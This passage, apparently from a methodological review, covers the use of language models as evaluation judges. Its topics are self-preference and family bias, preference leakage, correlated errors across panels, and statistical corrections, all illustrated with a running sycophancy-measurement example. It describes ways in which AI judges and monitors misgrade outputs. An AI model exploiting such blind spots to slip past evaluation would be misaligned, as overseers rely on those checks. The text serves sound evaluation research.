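| Gemini | 10% | 20% |
| GPT | 16% | 22% |

The Gemini judge flags Gemini's replies 6 points less often than the GPT judge does, but it also flags GPT's replies 2 points less often. Subtracting that general leniency leaves a gap of 4 points, which could come from the Gemini judge favouring Gemini, the GPT judge favouring GPT, or both. To find out which, the researcher needs judges from other families to label the same replies.

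### Is the family effect quality or familiarity?

Having different judges grade the same answers controls for differences in the average quality of each family's answers, but it can't show whether a judge is wrong to favour its own family. A Qwen judge may follow a Qwen model's reasoning better than other judges do, and detect real merits that they miss.

Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the judges' verdicts with human ones. Three researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. One researcher did not meet the quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on the matched pairs, the coefficient for a judge and an answer's model belonging to the same family was 0.370. Adding the human verdicts as a measure of quality changed it to 0.382.

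If judges favoured models from their own family mainly for merits that people also see, adding the human verdicts should have lowered the coefficient. It did not fall, which is useful but not conclusive evidence against that explanation. The two remaining annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs (kappa 0.48), so their labels are a noisy measure of quality. The regression also leaves out every pair on which they disagreed, and those are probably the pairs where a small difference in quality would matter most.

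A judge may also favour text that is familiar to it. The researchers measured how predictable each answer was to the judge by the log-probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. These averaged −0.69 per token for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. A typical token in a related model's answer was therefore about twice as probable to the judge (exp(0.69) ≈ 2).

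When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to a regression that already controlled for several measures of quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant. Belonging to the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds by about 1.35 before the adjustment and 1.12 after it.

This does not prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Two related models may have learned the same habits, such as opening with a summary, from similar training data. Those habits could make an answer more predictable and separately earn it a better grade. In this type of regression, adding a variable can also change the other coefficients even if the effect does not work through that variable. And the familiarity measure covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. A stronger test would change how predictable an answer is without changing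 its quality.

Before this study, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had already proposed that judges prefer familiar text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they measured self-preference in eight models and found that it was significant in GPT-4. They noted that judges favoured their own answers without being told which answers were theirs. On this account, a judge prefers the kind of text it would be likely to write, which would include text by other models in its family, even if it doesn't recognise itself as the author.

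Experiments that change the wording offer more direct but inconclusive evidence. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in one common style. The self-preference score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. This suggests that style accounts for much of the score. But these scores were calculated without the baseline for hard questions, so some of the 18.7 points probably came from guessing. The rewriting may also have made the answers more similar in quality, which would lower the score of a judge that guesses.

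Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, start from the assumption that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. They report that leading models can tell their own answers from others even without labels. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, as one would expect if small clues in the wording reveal the author. But a full paraphrase, which should remove more of these clues, could reverse this reduction. A judge may therefore be responding to the content as well as the wording, for instance because it still agrees with the answer it gave.

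Roytburg and colleagues reran Mahbub and Feng's comparisons on reading-comprehension questions using a baseline of their own, and self-preference disappeared for two of the three judges. The third, Llama 4 Scout, chose its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often than other models' wrong answers. Researchers should therefore check that a judge favours its own answers before they try to explain why.

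### Why do studies disagree about the size of the effect?

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared nine judges' scores with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. After adjusting for quality, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave systematically higher scores to their own answers, and that some judges also favoured answers from their own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) also found same-family preference in rubric-based evaluation, so giving a judge a rubric doesn't necessarily remove it.

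At least one recent check found little sign of family bias. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (October 2026) studied whether models keep following an instruction, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, throughout a long conversation, with GPT-5.4 as the main judge. To test for family bias, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same 200 replies from seven models. The largest apparent family preference was GPT-5.4's, at 1.2 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant. All three judges ranked the models in the same order.

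This check could easily have missed a modest effect. If the 200 replies were evenly divided among the seven models, about 57 came from the two GPT models. Changing a single label would then move the GPT family's pass rate by nearly 2 points, more than the largest preference found. The result makes a very large bias unlikely, but it is compatible with one like the 6.7-point lift in Awuni and colleagues' panel.

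The task may also explain part of the difference. A judge's style preferences have little room to affect a count of bullet points, but much more room to affect a decision about which answer is better. The results from Roytburg and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Their baseline removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference on MATH500 but only about 68% on questions about truthfulness. But on MMLU, whose questions also have definite answers, 7 of the 11 judges still significantly favoured their own wrong answers, by as much as 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

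The measured bias also depends on how researchers choose and score the answers. If two answers are equally good, a slight preference can decide the verdict, so Jinming Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs should produce larger figures than a set with many clear winners. A slight preference changes a yes-or-no label on a single reply only if the reply is close to the borderline. The 30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and the 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 therefore measure different things, and the first judge is not necessarily 25 times as biased as the second.

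The studies also used different judges. Roytburg and colleagues used mostly open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, and Awuni and colleagues used only such models, while Zhu and Yuan used commercial models from 2026. Newer judges are not necessarily fairer, however. The 20 models that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested included several released in 2025, and their biases ran strongly in both directions. The average bias of such a group could be close to zero even if hardly any of the models were neutral.

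## Why use a judge from another model family, and what does it leave unsolved?

Some judges favour models from their own family, and a researcher can't tell whether hers does without testing it. Choosing a judge from another family avoids much of the problem. If the subject model is a Gemini model, a Claude judge can't show direct self-preference or favour its own family, because it never grades text from a Claude model.

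A judge's preference for its own family matters most when the models being graded are close in quality. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval top ten. The median gap was 1.09 points. In medicine, Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, in a list of eight, than judges from other families ranked the same answers.

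An outside judge also shares slightly fewer errors with the subject model, but most of the overlap remains. If both have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark the subject model's mistake as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33%. After adjustment for accuracy, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to this rate. In a second set of 349 models, it added 6.6 points, and a shared architecture added another 7.6.

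Using several families also keeps one model from writing, checking and grading the same test, which is why Jianlin Chen and colleagues gave those jobs to different families. In an example of the risk, Dietz and colleagues used Umbrela, a language model grader, both to re-sort each system's results from a 2024 search competition and to grade the new order. The re-sorting improved the results according to human assessors, but Umbrela's scores greatly overstated their quality. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on Umbrela's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 on human ones. The two sets of labels put different systems ahead in 18% of pairs, more than twice the share for the original entries.

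### The case for using the same model

Hamel Husain, an engineer who advises companies on testing AI products, thinks using a different model as the judge is often unnecessary. In *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025), he argues that the judge does a different task from the subject model and should be assessed by how well its labels match people's. He recommends using judges that answer one narrow yes-or-no question, and measuring their true positive and true negative rates against human labels set aside for testing. He reports that developers can usually reach good agreement on such a task by revising the judge. He would start with the most capable model available and try a different one only if agreement stays poor, because adding a provider takes real effort in some organisations.

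This is sound advice for a developer who monitors one product. If a Gemini judge is lenient towards a Gemini assistant, human labels on that assistant's replies will reveal the leniency as a low true positive rate.

The argument is weaker when the aim is to compare models. Suppose 30% of the replies from each of two models, one Gemini and one GPT, are sycophantic. A Gemini judge catches 70% of the sycophantic replies from Gemini and 85% of those from GPT, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies from each. It will report 24.5% sycophancy for Gemini and 29% for GPT. A validation that used only Gemini's replies would not reveal this difference. Husain's method can still work, but it needs human labels for every subject model, including any added later.

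### What if the outside judge is weaker?

A researcher who studies one of the strongest models may find that every judge from another family is less capable. Kim and colleagues examined what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The error in a subject model's measured accuracy is then

measured accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the subject model is right

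Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and marks a subject model's answer correct when it matches its own. One subject model answers 90 correctly, including 66 that the judge also gets right, so it loses credit for the other 24. Both are wrong on 6 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the subject model gains 3.6 points, for a measured accuracy of 69.6%. A weaker subject model answers 50 correctly, including 42 that the judge also gets right, so it loses 8 points. Both are wrong on 22 questions, and at the same 60% rate it gains 13.2 points, for a measured accuracy of 55.2%. The measured gap between the two subject models is about 14 points, although the true gap is 40.

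Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. These errors may be smaller when a judge reads a full solution, since it can sometimes recognise a correct argument that it could not have produced. Giving the judge a reference solution also helps.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, even the best statistical correction for its bias can at most halve the number of correct labels a researcher needs. A researcher choosing between a strong judge from the subject model's family and a weaker one from outside should therefore test both on the same human labels, separately for each subject model.

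### What counts as another family?

Some models are more closely related than others. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly different models word their answers. Dated versions of the same model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike than the average pair, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for different sizes of one generation and 0.8 to 0.9 for different generations from one company.

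Switching to another model from the same company may therefore not be enough. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine models, while the two other judges ranked it fourth. The results could not show whether this was family preference or a real disagreement about quality, and the paper treats Luna's combined rank as its least trustworthy result.

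Models from different companies can also be unexpectedly similar. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

A model can have two lineages. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, started from Meta's Llama and was then trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Its weights place it in the Llama family, but its answers may still be familiar to a GPT judge.

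### Preference leakage

Developers often train one model, called the student, on text written by another, called the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Dawei Li, Renliang Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students whose teacher is related to the judge, even when the students belong to a different family.

They had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate student copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each teacher's answers. They started from versions of the students without earlier instruction training, because that training could have included other models' text. The students then answered the questions in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and the teachers judged their answers.

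In one match-up on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral student it had taught to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8% of the same comparisons. The preference leakage score shows how far each teacher's support for its own student lies above the two judges' average:

½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05] = 18.4%

When the students are evenly matched, the score equals the gap between the two judges' win rates, here 18.3 percentage points. The next table gives the average scores over both benchmarks.

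| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The high scores all involve Gemini. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased, and it will be near zero if both have the same preferences. GPT-4o and Llama could each favour their own students over Gemini's and still get a score of zero with each other. Dawei Li and colleagues also had three people compare answers to 100 questions. Measured against their judgments, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

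The team then varied the link between the judge and the teacher, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini match-up.

| Link between judge and teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

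In the second row, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training text for a new Mistral student. The judge had written none of the student's training text, yet most of the preference remained. The low score in the last row may partly reflect the older judges' weakness, since frequent guessing makes a judge's preference less consistent.

The score also depended on the training method. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from. It was −2.7% when the student had four of the teacher's answers in its prompt and no extra training. When the training text came from a mixture of sources, the score rose with the teacher's share of it, with no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

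The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so recognition is unlikely to explain why they favoured them. A small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the text. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Teachers can pass on other traits in this way. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students picked up their teachers' leanings towards the views of particular demographic groups from ordinary task data that contained no opinion questions.

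One remedy is to use judges from neither the teacher's family nor the student's. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) did this with a panel of Gemini, Nemotron and Mistral judges, which graded against the source article. Grading against the teacher's answer instead would have rewarded students for copying the teacher. But most developers don't disclose all their training data, so researchers can rarely be sure that a judge and a subject model are unrelated. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026), a ranking study, kept its training and evaluation judges separate but acknowledges that its term "leakage-free" does not cover pre-training data.

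### How should researchers assign judges to several subject models?

A researcher testing one subject model can pick a judge from another family. If there are several subject models and each gets a different outside judge, the choice of judge becomes a new confounder, because some judges are stricter than others.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Five judges scored two small models that give feedback to dental hygiene students, one based on IBM's Granite and the other on Qwen. The Granite model's average correctness score ranged from 0.730 with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge to 0.950 with a Granite judge, while the two models never differed by more than 0.036 under the same judge. If GPT-6.1 Sol had graded only the Granite model and Google's Gemma only the Qwen model, the Qwen model would have scored higher, 0.942 to 0.730. Nearly all of that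 gap is due to the choice of judge, even though neither judge is from the same family as the model it would have graded. When each judge graded both models, Gemma scored the Qwen model 0.016 higher, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the Granite model 0.029 higher.

Dietz and colleagues describe two ways to avoid having a judge grade models from its own family. One is to reserve a model family for judging and never use it as a subject. Every subject model is then graded equally strictly, and the cost is low. But the single judge's blind spots affect every result, the reserved family can't be tested, and subject models trained on its text may still have an advantage.

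The alternative is to use judges from several families and leave out the verdicts of any judge related to the subject model. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, builds this rule into its design, so that no judge's score for its own family enters the results. The rule has a side effect when the subject models come from different families, because each one loses a different judge. In this invented example, the cells show the share of replies labelled sycophantic:

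| Judge | Gemini's replies | GPT's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Left out | 16% | 26% |
| GPT | 20% | Left out | 30% |
| Llama | 26% | 26% | Left out |
| Average | 23% | 21% | 28% |

Gemini appears more sycophantic than GPT, but only because the lenient Gemini judge counts towards GPT's average and not towards Gemini's own. The Llama judge, the only one from outside both families, flagged the two equally often. Comparing two subject models only through judges unrelated to both solves the problem. With more models, the researcher can fit

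score = level of the subject model + strictness of the judge

to all the cells that remain. In the example this gives Gemini and GPT the same level and puts Llama 10 points higher. The method assumes that a judge is equally strict with every unrelated subject model.

Excluding judges from a model's own family can introduce a larger bias than it removes. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges rated models that asked questions in a game about research papers. Each judge rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but the Gemma judge rated every model about 1.2 points higher. If the other two judges were equally strict, excluding related judges and taking plain averages would put the Gemma model 0.6 points behind an equally good rival, because only the Gemma model's average would leave out the Gemma judge's higher scores. The rankings were more robust than the averages,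 since GPT-5.4 came first under every judge.

Having every judge grade every subject model requires more judgments. With four judges, four subject models and 300 replies per subject model, the total is 4,800, compared with 1,200 for one reserved judge. Grading the related pairs is still worthwhile, even though they don't count towards the scores, because it lets the researcher measure family preference in her own data. She should choose the judges before she sees the results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, relative to a panel balanced between families.

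### How many independent opinions does a panel provide?

A panel is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Kohli tested this in May 2026 with nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main task, language inference, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common label.

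If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their average verdict is as noisy as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. At this correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes (1 / 0.391). On two more sets of language inference questions, the nine judges provided 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes.

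All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and they matched the human majority on 90.9% of these. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, instead of 9.1%.

Choosing judges from different families helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the three most correlated pairs were all judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93.

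Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentences, but that can't explain all of them, because the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also ran the judges on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, which have fixed correct answers, and found 1.99 effective votes. In both tasks, the judges choose from a short list, so judges may be more or less correlated when they score long, open-ended answers.

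Larger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Chao Li, Yingying Yu and Yunfeng Li, 2026) reports that 32 judges provided 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on questions from the same three language inference collections. A different panel of 32, labelling toxic comments, provided 1.68. The count depends on the aim, however. The first panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human labels per question when the measure was how closely its mix of labels matched the mix among people.

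They also found that replacing one or two of the most accurate judges in a small panel with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so part of that gain may be luck.

### Can a panel still beat a single judge?

The best-known evidence for panels seems to conflict with Kohli's results. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different families, which cost less than a seventh as much to run. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

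| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but it beat its best member by no more than 0.014 on two of them and scored below Claude 3 Haiku on the third. GPT-4 was also an unusually weak judge here. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

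The panel's error also varied less from one subject model to another. On questions that required several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge reported for various subject models with the accuracy according to people. The standard deviation of these differences was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge.

Kohli's data show how both findings can be true. On the main set of sentence pairs, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, the best judge 71.8% and the panel 72.0%. The panel was clearly better than a typical member but no better than the best one. On the other two language inference sets, it was worse than the best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel is a reasonable choice for a researcher who doesn't know which judge is best. If she has enough human labels to find out, a single judge may do as well or better,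 but she will lose the panel's protection against that judge's preference for its own model family.

### What does agreement between families show?

Shared errors may be a bigger problem with more capable judges. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on their wrong answers, even across companies and architectures. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

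Goel and colleagues then tested whether such similarity affects grades. They measured similarity with a version of Cohen's kappa that defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two models of the same accuracy if their mistakes were unrelated. Nine judges marked open-ended answers from a large group of models without seeing a solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, including models from other families. With the subject models' accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). A judge that makes the same mistakes as a subject model will accept them, so using a judge from another family does not guarantee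 neutral grades.

Judges can also make the same errors because they all follow the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that typed decision models and ordinary language model judges shared many errors, and that using each company's higher-tier models did not change this. Adding a judge from another family would not fix two of the possible causes the paper gives, which are that the human labels follow unstated conventions and that every judge tends to read the rubric too literally.

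*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, October 2026) tested instructions that tell AI companions when to use what they remember about a user. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both preferred the replies written with the new instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. But when a GPT model wrote the replies, GPT-6 Pro leaned slightly against the instructions and Fable 5.1 in favour of them.

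The two judges also used a five-point scale to score replies written without the new instructions. GPT-6 Pro's scores minus Fable 5.1's were 0.27 points higher for GPT's replies than for other models' replies, and 0.18 points lower for Claude's. Each judge thus favored its own company's model relative to the other judge. With only two judges, Guo and colleagues could not tell whether one or both were biased.

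Guo and colleagues treat the agreement on the overall result as evidence of consistency and say that only a study with people can validate the result. The same applies to the sycophancy study. If judges from three families all find model A more sycophantic than model B, the result does not depend on one judge's quirks or its bias toward its own family. But all three could still be counting sympathy as flattery. To find out, the researcher needs human labels. Some of them should be for replies on which the judges were unanimous, because comparing the judges with each other won't reveal a mistake they all make.

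## How are the controls combined in one study?

An imperfect judge can still compare two subject models, but it should make the same errors on both. The formula from Collot and colleagues shows that equal errors mostly shrink a real difference. They can't create one, whereas unequal errors can make two models look different when they behave identically.

Suppose models A and B are both sycophantic in 20% of their replies. The sycophancy judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 for both. Its true negative rate is 0.85 for A but only 0.75 for B, which writes longer replies. The share of replies that the judge labels sycophantic is

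observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + (1 − true negative rate) × (1 − true rate)

A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30%

B: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 38%

B appears 8 points more sycophantic, although there is no real difference. If the judge instead made the same errors on B as on A, and B really flattered users in 30% of its replies, the observed rates would be 30% for A and 37.5% for B. The judge's labels alone can hardly distinguish the two cases.

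When the true rates of sycophancy are equal, a difference in true negative rates creates a false gap equal to that difference multiplied by the share of honest replies. For a difference in true positive rates, the multiplier is the share of sycophantic replies. If 20% of replies are sycophantic, a 10-point difference in the true negative rate creates a false gap of 8 points, while the same difference in the true positive rate creates a gap of 2 points. False alarms are therefore the main danger when the behaviour is uncommon.

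A wordier model may well win more of the comparisons that people would rate as ties. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when the judge picked a winner between two responses that people had rated as tied, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time.

### Correcting the observed rates

If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, she can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. The standard correction comes from medical screening:

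corrected rate = (observed rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

A: (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%

B: (0.38 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%

This works because each model has its own error rates. If she pools the human labels and uses the average true negative rate of 0.80 for both, the result is

A: (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 14%

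B: (0.38 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 26%

A shared correction divides every gap by the same number, here 0.70, whether or not the gap is real, so the false gap grows from 8 points to more than 11. She therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each condition she compares.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and gives a confidence interval for it. The correction allows the labelled set to contain a different share of sycophantic replies than the test set. But the paper's main analysis assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label, and a judge that makes more errors on long replies breaks that assumption.

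*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can fail badly on real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's raw marks put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points.

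The diagnostic for this failure is Youden's J, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model separately removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval for the difference between the two models then ran from −64 to +53 points.

The second judge would not have exposed the mistake. Gemma 4 31B's raw marks also placed Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points, even though the two models belong to the same family. A researcher might have trusted the result because two judges from different families agreed so closely.

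The evidence of a difference in error rates was weaker in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The subject models were practically equal, but the shared correction still produced a significant gap of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction, especially when the models are close.

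### How much human labelling can a judge save?

Even when every subject model needs its own human labels, keeping the judge can make the estimate more precise than using those labels alone. One method, prediction-powered inference, takes the rate at which the judge flags all replies and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones. If the judge flags 38% of all of B's replies, and in the labelled sample it flags 37% where people flag 19%, the estimate is 38% − (37% − 19%) = 20%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its labels predict the human labels poorly.

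The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error in the example. People and the judge have both labelled 300 random replies from each model, and the judge alone has labelled another 1,700.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| Standard correction for each model | ±6.0 | ±8.0 | ±10.0 |
| PPI++ for each model | ±3.6 | ±3.9 | ±5.3 |

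The standard correction is less precise here than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena data for all seven judges they tried, including Claude Opus 4.6, although on AlpacaEval the correction was more precise than human labels alone when GPT-4.1 mini was the judge. PPI++ does better in the example, but it needs a random sample of each model's replies. If the researcher adds sycophantic replies to the labelled set, she has to reweight them or use the standard correction.

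Even the best method has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.43 for A and 0.29 for B. However many replies the judge labels, 300 human labels can do the work of about 525 for A and 420 for B.

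The factor-of-two limit that Kohli cites follows from this formula, because ρ² is at most one half when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the subject model. In experiments by Dorner and colleagues with models from 2024 and earlier, the saving exceeded that limit only when strong judges graded a much weaker model. The saving could also be larger if judging is much easier than the task itself, as may be the case for recognising flattery.

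These labels are needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, two models would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee a correct ranking.

### One regression for several biases

Error rates for each model show that a comparison is biased but not why. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, proposes fitting one statistical model to all the grades, with a separate term for each possible influence on them. The proposed method is meant to assess the judge and answer the main research question at the same time.

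In *Skewed Score*, Magda Dubois and colleagues introduce the terms over several examples. Put together for the sycophancy judge, they give

probability of the label "sycophantic" = logistic(baseline + subject + judge + slope × length + family)

- The subject term estimates how sycophantic a subject model appears when the other terms are held constant.
- The judge term estimates how readily a particular judge gives the label. If the human annotators are included as graders, it shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than they are.
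- The slope estimates how strongly a judge's labels depend on length. Each grader has its own slope, so the researcher can compare the judge's with the human one.
- The family term applies only when the judge and the subject model belong to the same family, and estimates the extra leniency or strictness in those cases.

The paper's own version of the family term is more flexible, with a separate coefficient for every pair of grader and subject model. This can matter in cases like the running example, where the judge is 0.54 above the human annotators for A (30% against 20%) and 0.90 above them for B (38% against 20%), on the scale inside the logistic function. A single judge term can't fit both numbers. Either the length slope explains the 0.36 difference, or the judge treats B differently for some other reason.

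The same framework can show why graders disagree. In one example, the usual agreement statistic was below zero, which suggests the graders had almost nothing in common. Most of the disagreement came from human graders consistently giving higher scores than the judges. When Magda Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average offset, the simulated agreement rose substantially.

The examples in the 2025 paper all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without measuring any real judge. The 2026 ICML version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, puts more emphasis on correcting the biases it finds, but its examples are also simulated. *Play Favorites* applied a similar regression, which includes human ratings, to real grades. The judges' scores rose with length, but adding a length term for each judge barely changed the estimates of self-preference and family preference.

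Like other length controls, the regression can remove part of the sycophancy being measured, for instance if B's flattery consists of extra paragraphs of praise. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the share of top-two answers recovered fell from 58% to 52% when the effect of length was removed on a set whose reference ranking favoured detailed answers. Including human labels in the regression helps because they show how closely length and sycophancy are actually related.

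### A complete validation of the sycophancy judge

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether models A and B differ by as much as 10 points. Both answer the same 2,000 prompts at the same temperature, and her judge comes from a third model family. Before looking at any results, she finalizes the judge's prompt and writes down what would count as failure. The limits below are illustrative, and a study of smaller differences would need stricter ones.

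| Step | Material | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 300 random replies from each model | J below 0.5 for either model, or a clear difference in error rates between the models |
| Matched pairs | 100 neutral pairs and 100 construct pairs, half from each model | The label changes in more than 10 neutral pairs, or fails to change in more than 30 construct pairs |
| Injected features | 200 honest replies, with and without each feature | A statistically significant net shift of more than 5 points |
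| Length | The honest replies from the first step, plus 100 short honest replies with padding | A net shift of more than 5 points after padding, or different error rates for the two models at similar lengths |
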